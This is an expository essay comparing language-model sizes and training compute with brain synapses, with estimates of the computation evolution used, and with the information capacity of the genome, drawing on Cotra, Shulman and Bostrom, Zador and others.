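The most capable artificial networks don't copy any brain. Language models are networks that learn to predict text one piece, or token, at a time, and their developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so exact comparisons have to use models whose parameters anyone can download. The French company Mistral released one with a trillion parameters, Large 4, in October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

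Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, also has a trillion parameters, but it uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Most of its parameters belong to groups called experts. For each token, every layer that contains experts selects a few of them and leaves the rest idle. This gives two ratios to the human cortex's roughly 1.5 × 10^14 synapses:

- All parameters: 1.5 × 10^14 ÷ 10^12 = 150 synapses per parameter
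- Active parameters: 1.5 × 10^14 ÷ 3.2 × 10^10 ≈ 4,700 synapses per parameter

The total parameter count is the better measure of what a network can store, because different tokens use different experts. The active parameter count is more useful for estimating computation, but comparing it with all the synapses in the cortex exaggerates the gap, because most of those synapses are also idle at any given moment. At Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, a typical synapse receives a signal about once every six seconds.

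Comparing the operations themselves is fairer. Kimi K2 needs about 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP, for each token. Writing 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone speaks, takes about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a three-hundredth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match the brain.

Kimi K2 can write software and discuss philosophy, even though its trillion parameters are, by a rough estimate, fewer than the synapses in a macaque's cortex. If a mouse's cortex has 10 million neurons with 4,000 synapses each, it has about 4 × 10^10 synapses, and Kimi K2 has 25 times as many parameters. The same calculation for a macaque's 1.7 billion cortical neurons gives at least 7 × 10^12 synapses, or about seven times Kimi K2's parameter count.

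Defenders of the size premise can reply that a parameter does more than a synapse, because it is usually more precise and a language model reuses it at every position in a text. Precision explains only part of the gap, since a trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, 44 times less than the 88 terabytes the cortex could store at 4.7 bits per synapse. Reuse might explain the rest, but nobody has independently measured how many synapses a reused parameter is equivalent to. If defenders simply chose the number that closes the gap, no evidence could count against the premise.

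The closed models may be larger, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of its models that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model trained within that limit on 10 trillion tokens, fewer than Kimi K2 used, could have at most about 1.7 trillion active parameters, though its total parameter count could be several times higher.

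### What these networks can and can't do

The clearest evidence against a brain-sized minimum comes from DeepSeekMath-V2, a model of known size that DeepSeek released in November 2025. It has about 685 billion parameters and scored 118 out of 120 on the problems of the 2024 Putnam competition for North American university students, in which the best human contestant scored 90. The model wrote and checked many attempts at each proof, which took far more computation than writing a single answer but no additional parameters.

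Larger or newer systems can work on much longer problems. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports lengths of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

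AI systems have also solved problems that no person had. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes how one of the company's models found the core of a faster method for a basic logic problem without human input. Most computer scientists had assumed no such method existed.

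Using so many agents complicates the comparison with a single brain. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do as much work as one agent working nonstop for a century. If each used as much computation as Kimi K2 does at 50 tokens a second, their combined rate would have been 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about thirty times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. All the agents could share one set of parameters, so this higher rate does not support the claim that a machine needs as many connections as a brain. It does mean that a small network can make up for its size by working faster and in parallel.

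Progress has been uneven. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Controlling a body is one of the weaker areas. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models ten tasks with a simulated robot, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Specialised systems do better on narrow jobs. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that its robot models picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

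Models also make mistakes that people rarely would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

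Someone who believes in the size premise can therefore say that no AI yet matches an average person at everything, and that the missing abilities might be the ones that need a brain's worth of connections. This is a fair defence, but it gives up a lot. The premise no longer applies to proving theorems or writing programs, which people once treated as the height of human intelligence. (These models also learned from an enormous amount of text that human brains produced, but that concerns how a network acquires an ability more than how large it must be to have it.)

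Size probably doesn't explain the abilities that language models lack, either. A fruit fly walks, flies and avoids obstacles with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and a honeybee finds its way home with a million. Language models have far more parameters than either insect has synapses, yet they control bodies badly. Animals had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these skills, while language models learn mainly from text, which contains little information about how to move a hand. A person's hands and eyes can do much more than a bee's legs and eyes, so some human skills may still need a larger network than any in use today. To show that, researchers would have to find abilities that improve only in a larger network, no matter how well they train the smaller one.

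## How much searching natural selection did

According to the search premise, finding the right arrangement takes a search about as large as natural selection's. To test this, we need to estimate how large that search was. Most estimates multiply the number of animals alive at any time by the computation in their nervous systems and by how long nervous systems have existed. Others start from the energy that reaches Earth or the number of atoms in living things. The estimates range from about 10^37 to 10^60 FLOP, largely because people disagree about what counts as part of the search.

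### Counting the candidates

The simplest measure of an evolutionary search is the number of candidates it tries. Shulman and Bostrom report that in 2004 the computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. The total depends mainly on bacteria and similar single-celled organisms. About 5 × 10^30 of them are alive today, more than Baum's low figure. If a population that size had replaced itself once a year for three billion years, the total would be about 10^40.

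Baum used the count to argue that evolution could not have worked by brute force. DNA has four letters, so 10^40 trials are enough to test every possible sequence of only about 66 letters. A human genome has about three billion. Evolution must have found improvements by altering designs that already worked, which fits Moravec's account of building in stages.

To estimate the computation needed to repeat the search, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of creatures, because a count of creatures treats a bacterium and a chimpanzee as equal. In an evolutionary algorithm, making a new candidate usually takes little computation, and most of the computation goes to running the fitness function. For intelligence, that function would probably have to simulate how each candidate's brain develops, learns and behaves.

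### A billion years of insects in one year

Shulman and Bostrom left out evolution before nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. Much of evolution's search may have gone into the molecules that power cells, which engineers don't need because computers run on electricity. Baum thought that some earlier developments matter for AI, because genomes are organised so that small changes can improve the designs they encode. If he was right, engineers would need to supply a good encoding or search for one.

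To count the neurons in all living animals, Shulman and Bostrom started with 10^19 insects. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, but most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom gave every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They then multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, which brought the total to 10^25. Humans contribute almost nothing to this total. Before farming, there were fewer than 10 million humans, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

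To replay a billion years in one year, a computer would have to simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time. The speed it needs is therefore 10^25 × 10^9 × the FLOP/s per neuron. Multiplying that speed by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total:

| How the program models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year replay | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as single units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
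| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multi-compartment | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end is consistent with their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. That figure would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP per second, and the least demanding method they mention takes at least 1.

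The error affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that another century of progress in computing hardware would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add about 15 orders of magnitude and reach 10^31 FLOP/s, so their conclusion is clearly true for 10^34 but doubtful for the figure they printed.

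Only the totals in the last column can be compared with training compute, because the speeds depend on how long the replay is allowed to take.

### Why worms dominate the sum

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, arrived at a lower total. She wanted to forecast when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. For this she compared training compute with several quantities from biology, and evolution's total, which she called the evolution anchor, was the largest:

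10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The calculation covers the roughly 600 million years since the first neurons, rounded down. It treats the typical animal as a nematode, a tiny roundworm, and uses the middle of a range of 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes alive today as the population. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so 10^4 FLOP/s allows slightly more than one operation per synapse per second.

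A human brain does far more computation than a worm's, but worms are so numerous that their combined total is larger. Cotra put today's 7 billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 7 × 10^24 together, which is close to the worms' 10^25. But the human population has been this large only recently. The 10 million people alive before farming would have totaled 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' total. If that many people had lived throughout the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, their brains would have done 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's figure of 10^41.

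Cotra's estimate is closer to Shulman and Bostrom's than it looks. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so 10^21 nematodes have 3 × 10^23 neurons, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Using that rate with Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count and their billion years gives 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's total. The rest of the difference comes from how detailed the neuron model is.

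Most of the worms in the sum were not our ancestors, although Cotra calls the worm-like animal the "average ancestor". The lineages of nematodes and insects separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, so nearly all the computation in both estimates happened in lineages that did not lead to the human brain. Including them makes sense if each lineage was a separate attempt at intelligence and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed. But someone repeating the search could reasonably devote less computation to worms.

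Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on her others. She said it might be too low because it omits the precursors of neurons, and because simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She saw reasons to think that engineers could need less computation than evolution used, but kept 10^41 as her central figure partly to allow for what the estimate leaves out.

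### The cost of a world to live in

An animal's neurons respond to its surroundings, so simulating evolution means simulating those surroundings as well as brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra had left out the surroundings. For example, a program that learns the board game Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network.

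Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, so he gave two very different examples. Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. For a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere, he used the speed of a supercomputer built only to simulate weather and climate, which is 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, the two simulations would take 5 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^32 FLOP, both tiny fractions of 10^41.

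However, one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 worms, and a weather model does not represent anything as small as a worm. If simulating each worm's surroundings took as much computation as one game of Minecraft, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Sempere's post argued that simulating the environment would barely change the total computation. The brains in Cotra's estimate use 10^25 FLOP/s. Another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would provide about 10^10 FLOP/s for each of the 5 × 10^14 square metres of Earth's surface. A patch ten metres by ten would have 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly what a good graphics card can do, and the reader thought this was probably enough for detailed physics. Sempere doubted that the world could be divided so neatly, because animals and objects move between patches. The reader also admitted that giving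 each worm its own graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude.

In a passage quoted in the same discussion, Cotra had expected simulating brains to take more computation than simulating environments, because running a video game takes about as much computation as running the AI that plays it. This is plausible for large networks but not for worms. If simulating an animal's surroundings took as much computation as Minecraft, 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a worm's surroundings would take 50 million times as much as its brain, while a person's would take only a two-thousandth as much as the person's brain. Since nearly all of Cotra's total comes from tiny brains, it is unusually sensitive to how much computation the environment takes. A replay of evolution with fewer animals and larger brains would largely avoid this problem.

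*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger called Meandering Moose, goes much further and argues that neurons deserve no special place in the calculation. When a person learns, changes in the brain are the improvement itself. In evolution, what improves is DNA, and an animal's thoughts affect its DNA's success only by helping it survive and reproduce, as its heart and stomach also do. The blogger therefore proposed simulating molecules:

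10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for everything else × 10^16 seconds × 1 FLOP per atom per second = 10^60 FLOP

The post's answer is 10^70, but its inputs multiply to 10^60. That is too low to simulate molecules realistically, as the blogger partly acknowledges. An atom's movement depends on the atoms around it, and programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. At one FLOP per step, the total would be 10^75.

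Evolution selects whole animals, as the blogger says, but the question is how much computation it takes to get the same result, not to copy evolution exactly by simulating every atom. Doing a neuron's job is similarly different from imitating its every signal. Shulman and Bostrom thought the best environment for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be one that mimics nature as closely as possible. They expected an artificial one, designed to reward reasoning, to work better and require far less computation.

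*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* argues that more computation would not help a search whose space of possible designs contains nothing capable of human-level intelligence. Such a search would fail whether it used 10^41 FLOP or 10^60. Evolution's space included brains whose wiring changes during life and whose signals run in loops, and nobody knows how to specify an equivalent space for a computer to search. Lin also points out that simulated brains need bodies with senses and limbs, though she does not expect building a virtual world to be the main obstacle.

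### Working from Earth's energy

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil estimated an upper limit on evolution's computation from the energy available on Earth instead of counting animals. Landauer's principle limits how many bits a whole planet can erase with its energy supply, just as it does for a brain.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 review of criticisms of Cotra's estimate, set out Erdil's calculation in steps. Earth absorbs and re-radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so this energy could pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

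- Living things operate at about 300 kelvin, where each erasure takes a hundred times as much energy: 2 orders of magnitude.
- One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures: 2 to 3 orders.
- Real systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum: 4 to 5 orders.
- Most of Earth's energy never contributes to evolution: 2 to 3 orders.

Together these reductions remove 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving between 10^46 and 10^43 FLOP over a billion years. Erdil chose 10^45, or 10^36 a year, as a figure large enough to be safe.

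This method has the advantage that scientists know Earth's energy supply well, whereas estimates of the number of nematodes differ a hundredfold. The reductions are much less certain, and they limit only the computation that took place in nature. Simulating a process on a computer may take far more energy than the process itself used, and Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating Earth could take more energy than Earth receives.

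Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the limit by replacing Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a person, arguing that the average joule reaching Earth surely produces less computation than the average joule a person uses. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy a person uses per FLOP, counting either the energy the brain consumes or all the food a person eats. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's energy and 2 × 10^40 using food. Their best guesses were about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37, respectively.

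These limits do not follow from the method as described. A brain that runs on 20 watts and does 10^15 FLOP/s uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of Earth's energy, 4 × 10^33 joules, would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A limit of 6 × 10^40 requires assuming that only about one joule in three million went into computation. That may be reasonable, since plants capture only a small part of the sunlight that reaches them and nervous systems use only a small part of what plants capture. But the result then depends mostly on that assumption and is only weak evidence about whether Cotra's 10^41 was too high.

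Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledged such doubts, calling the conversion of energy into FLOP "very weird" and describing the work as a draft in their published summary. Their version of Erdil's calculation has a best guess of 6 × 10^41 FLOP, with upper and lower limits eleven orders of magnitude apart.

### Waste that an engineer could avoid

Someone trying to evolve intelligence on a computer could probably use less computation than evolution did, because natural selection did not act only on intelligence. Much of it drove other changes, such as the evolution of parasites and immune systems in response to each other. If only one in a thousand of the differences that determined which animals reproduced was related to intelligence, a search that selected only for intelligence might need up to a thousand times less computation.

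Natural selection often works against intelligence, too. A larger brain uses more energy and can take longer to mature, so a cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before they can benefit from what they have learned. An engineer simulating evolution can provide unlimited energy and remove predators, so that even a small improvement in learning is always an advantage.

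Luck also weakens selection. In the standard theory of population genetics, a new mutation that gives an animal 1 per cent more offspring on average has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population. Otherwise it disappears by chance, usually within a few generations. An engineer could test each candidate repeatedly and keep most of the real improvements, though detecting a difference as small as 1 per cent would take many tests.

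Those tests could be short. A worm that lives for a month uses its brain for about 2.6 million seconds. If a one-minute test could show whether it learns better than its parent, scoring it would take about 43,000 times less computation than simulating its brain for life. Shulman and Bostrom also thought a fitness function could probably evaluate an animal with far fewer operations than a lifelong simulation. The reduction would be smaller for abilities that take years to develop, such as learning a trade or raising a child.

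Evolution can also get stuck. If every small change to a design makes it worse, natural selection will keep the design even when a much better one is a few steps away. An engineer who notices this can allow more variation for a while or provide a series of increasingly hard tests. Natural selection favored whatever helped animals reproduce at the time, without any such series of tests.

Cotra adds that populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. The number of worms in the soil depends on how many the soil can feed, not on how many it would take to produce intelligence with the least computation. Halving the number of animals would halve her estimate, but it might not halve evolution's progress, because many of the animals would have had nearly the same design.

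Some items on Shulman and Bostrom's list save less computation than they seem to. They point out that an engineer could learn to avoid mutations that have always been lethal, which evolution keeps producing. If a mutation kills an embryo before its brain develops, though, avoiding it saves almost no neural computation, which is all the total counts. They also mention that evolution ignores similarities between the effects of different mutations. This is potentially a much larger waste, because a method that learned from those similarities could predict which changes were worth trying.

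These savings are hard to combine because they overlap. For example, an engineer who removes predators and parasites also removes some of the luck that repeated tests would correct. Three savings of a thousandfold each would remove nine orders of magnitude if they were independent, but fewer if they overlap. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the total saving "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

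### From what evolution used to what a search needs

That range of savings is wider than the gap between most of the estimates. The table subtracts each saving from four of the totals:

| Estimate | Evolution's total | After saving 5 orders | After saving 10 | After saving 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10^41 | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^16 |
| Erdil | 10^45 | 10^40 | 10^35 | 10^20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, highest | 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^46 | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^26 |
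| Molecular simulation | 10^60 | 10^55 | 10^50 | 10^35 |

The lowest result, 10^16 FLOP, is not believable. A single B200 chip can do that much computation in about two seconds, and people have used far more on evolutionary algorithms without producing human-level intelligence. If Cotra's total is about right, the saving must be well below 25 orders of magnitude. The other results are harder to rule out. With Shulman and Bostrom's highest total, a saving of 25 orders leaves 3 × 10^26 FLOP, only a few times more than companies have used to train some of their leading models. A saving of 10 orders leaves 3 × 10^41 FLOP, far beyond any planned computer.

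The search premise is therefore not very useful as an upper bound. It is reasonable to think that repeating everything evolution did would be enough, as long as success on Earth was not a rare accident. But 10^41 FLOP covers only the simulation of nervous systems. Using it as an upper bound also requires assuming that a suitable environment would take little extra compute and that the space of designs would contain something intelligent. If either assumption is wrong, the true upper bound could be many orders of magnitude higher, or 10^41 FLOP might never be enough.

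The premise has even less support as a lower bound. Evolution's total includes computation used on worms that were not our ancestors and on selection for parasite resistance, and there is no reason to think every search for intelligence must repeat this.

Trained networks provide more direct evidence against a floor. Google DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a professional level. Cotra's estimate implies that the animals of the past together did that much computation every hundredth of a second. Cotra points out that if training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. Anthropic stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. By Cotra's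 estimate, animals did 10^26 FLOP every ten seconds.

A defender of the premise can answer that these systems did not start from nothing. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, so both benefited from brains that evolution had already produced. This is a good reason not to treat 10^26 FLOP as all the computation needed to find intelligence from scratch. But engineers have access to human text, so they don't need to do all of that computation. DeepMind's Go programs also suggest that human examples aren't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo learned partly by imitating experts, while its successor learned without them by playing against itself. Go is far simpler than the world in which animals evolved, though, and the programmers could give the network the exact rules.

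## What the genome specifies and what a lifetime of learning adds

The result of evolution's search has to fit in a genome, because a child inherits its parents' DNA and not the wiring of their brains. The human genome has 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, so it can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared this capacity with the size of a complete list of the brain's connections. As Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculated, such a list needs about 37 bits to identify the target of each connection:

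10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out the strengths of the connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the list for the cortex alone at about 260 terabytes, which is still 350,000 times the genome's capacity. The shortfall is probably larger, because genes also have to build the rest of the body and much of the genome's sequence is close to random.

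The genome of the nematode C. elegans is large enough to specify which of its neurons connect. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table showing whether each one connects to each other one needs only 302 × 302, or about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 2 × 10^8 bits. Worms of the same inbred strain do have nearly identical wiring.

Larger brains didn't come with larger genomes. A mouse has about as much DNA as a person, and the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much. Zador infers from this that a small genome may be an advantage, since evolution could have made ours bigger. But most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences, so although it shows that genomes can grow, it doesn't show that they can easily hold more useful instructions.

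### Rules instead of a list

Genes can't list the connections, so they must specify rules for making them. The simplest example Zador gives is "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which produces a grid of any size. More useful rules rely on chemistry. A growing axon can follow molecules on the surfaces of other cells and connect only to cells that carry the right ones.

Rules for connecting neurons by cell type are also compact. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron, and the genome sets the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a nearby neuron of another. That takes a million probabilities, or one megabyte at a byte each, whether the brain has a million neurons or 86 billion. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Christoph Stöckl and colleagues that used an evolutionary algorithm to search for such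 probabilities. The resulting networks of spiking neurons could do some simple computations and control movement without training.

Genes can also specify how synapses change with experience. A rule such as "strengthen a synapse when the neurons on both sides fire together" takes very little information to encode, but it can set trillions of synapse strengths once the senses supply data. Innate drives influence what the animal learns from. For example, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer looking at faces when first shown them, so they soon see many examples, but they still have to learn which face belongs to which monkey.

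Some behaviour needs little or no learning. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of the other species still digs the burrow typical of its own. These animals have too little time to learn such skills by trial and error, so Zador concluded that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning. He calls the compression of this knowledge into so little DNA the "genomic bottleneck", and suggests that it forces evolution to produce general wiring patterns that also work in new situations.

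### Networks grown from a small "genome"

Shuvaev and colleagues in Zador's group tested the idea by training a small network, which represents the genome, to produce the connection strengths of a larger one. They gave each artificial neuron in the large network a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it once for every pair produces the whole large network.

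To find a good "genome", the researchers trained the large network on its task for a short time, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could. They replaced the large network's weights with this imperfect copy and repeated the process, 500 times in the simplest experiment. They then tested how well the large network did before any further training:

| Task | Compression | Result before further training |
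|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322 times | 94 per cent correct (98 when fully trained) |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79 per cent correct |
| Sorting small colour photographs into ten categories | 92 times | 76 per cent correct (89 when fully trained) |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3,500 times | almost as good as when fully trained |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9 times | close to fully trained |

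Guessing would score 10 per cent on the first three. When the researchers shuffled the weights produced for the digit task, the score fell to 10 per cent, so the small network had captured how the weights were arranged as well as their typical size.

These ratios are far below the 600,000 that a human genome would need, but larger networks could allow much greater compression if their tasks have enough regularity to exploit. The small network's minimum size grows only with the length of the labels, and doubling the number of neurons adds just one digit to each label.

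A bigger problem is that the "genome" gave the network a head start but didn't make it learn faster. On the photographs, compressed networks began at a higher score and then improved along the same curve as networks that started from random weights. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on a similar task with pictures of clothing. Transfer worked better from the photographs to pictures of house numbers. When the researchers carried over only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for an uncompressed copy. So there is some evidence that compression keeps the more general features, but not yet that it produces the fast learner Zador hoped for in 2019.

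The method also relies on copying what the large network has learned back into the genome, which evolution can't do because an animal's learning doesn't rewrite its DNA.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, avoided that copying step by training only the small network, though still with gradient descent. The modular network had to report whether the last few digits in a stream of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. Each time it succeeded, they added another module of neurons and one more digit to remember. With 80 neurons per module, each link between modules has 80 × 80 = 6,400 weights, so remembering 40 digits takes about 243,000 weights in these links. The number of parameters in the small network hardly grew as the task got harder. This is a favourable case, because every module does nearly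 the same job. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) extends the approach to networks that change as they mature, using one compact generator to produce the wiring for each age.

### How fast selection can add information

The genome's size limits how much information evolution can have stored in it, and several biologists have tried to calculate how quickly selection can add that information. Information here means how far selection has made the genome differ from what chance would produce. For example, selection adds 2 bits when it fixes one particular letter at a position where any of the four could have been.

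Suppose a couple has 16 children and only 2 survive to reproduce. If the deaths depend entirely on genes, selection picks one child in eight, which adds at most 3 bits of genetic information, because 2^3 = 8. Real selection is weaker, since many deaths are due to chance. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Motoo Kimura calculated a rate equivalent to about 0.29 bits per generation and estimated that selection had added about 10^8 bits, or 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

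The human and chimpanzee lineages separated between five and eight million years ago, according to Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace*. If they separated six million years ago and a generation lasts 20 years, 300,000 generations have passed since. At Kimura's rate, selection would have added 87,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, which is less than the text of a short magazine article. Even at 3 bits per generation, it would have added only about 110 kilobytes.

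In 1995 Robert Worden derived a similarly strict limit, a small fraction of a bit per generation for any one part of an animal's traits. He concluded that too little time had passed since the split for a dedicated language-learning mechanism to evolve. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, an article on a personal website, calls this conclusion highly dubious and objects that Worden ignored the mixing of genes in sexual reproduction and selection among sperm.

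David MacKay made a stronger case against the limit in 1999. He found that sex can raise the information a population gains per generation from about 1 bit to around the square root of the number of genetic positions under selection, because mixing the parents' genes brings good variants together and lets selection remove many bad ones at once. With 10^8 such positions, the population would gain 10,000 bits per generation, so the time since the split would hardly be a constraint. Worden replied that MacKay's model assumes each gene adds to fitness independently, which real genes don't do.

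Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised a limit of 1 bit per generation for mammals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, but later added that simulations had not matched it.

The most general analysis mostly contradicts the strict limits. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved that the maximum rate depends on population size as well as on how much fitness varies within the population. Kimura and Worden had in effect assumed strong selection that leaves nothing to chance, which stores information very inefficiently. Weak selection on many genes can store up to N times as much for the same variation in fitness, where N is the population size. In one simulation with 40 individuals and 1,000 genes, selection maintained 88 bits in total, although each gene held less than a tenth of a bit.

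This is an upper bound, so it doesn't tell us how much human ancestors actually gained. The DNA gives a separate limit. Human and chimpanzee genomes are about 99 per cent the same, so they differ at roughly 30 million letters. At 2 bits each, that makes 7.5 megabytes, and only about half of the changes happened in our own lineage. Most of those probably spread by chance. (Inserted, deleted and duplicated stretches of DNA add further differences, which this sum leaves out.)

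At most a few megabytes of genetic information, and perhaps only kilobytes, separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. That is too little to contain much detailed knowledge, but a small instruction can have a large effect. A macaque's cortex has 1.7 billion neurons. If the cells that produce them went through three extra rounds of division, each doubling their number, the cortex would have about 14 billion neurons, close to the human number.

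Some of the changes seem to affect the brain. UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025) reports on stretches of DNA that changed about ten times faster than expected after the split. Researchers compared the effects of these stretches in human and chimpanzee neurons grown from cell lines, and concluded that they had helped human brain development. The earlier study that Scientific American covered found that genes active in the human brain had evolved more slowly than before. The two findings are compatible because most of the fast-changing stretches lie outside genes and control when and where genes are active.

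Zador knows of no fundamental principle in the human brain that a mouse's brain lacks, so he thinks the step from mouse to human may be much smaller than the step from machine to mouse. Good's argument about the lizard is similar. If Zador is right, nearly all of the evolutionary search went into abilities that humans share with other mammals.

### Evolution or a lifetime?

People disagree about whether training a network from random weights corresponds to evolution, which produced the brain, or to one person's childhood and education. The difference is enormous, since evolution's total is around 10^41 FLOP by Cotra's estimate, while a lifetime's is about 10^24:

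10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

The first factor is Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. His range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would give between 10^22 and 10^26.

Steven Byrnes argues that training an AI model corresponds to a human lifetime of learning rather than to evolution. In his analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that an AI researcher writes, which sets out the network's structure, its learning rule and what counts as success. Running that code on data corresponds to growing up, and evolution corresponds to the researchers' work of designing the code. The sizes fit this view. Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes, over 2,000 times what a human genome can hold, so they are more like a brain's synapses than like its genes. It also fits that people learn the vocabulary of English or Mandarin rather than inherit it.

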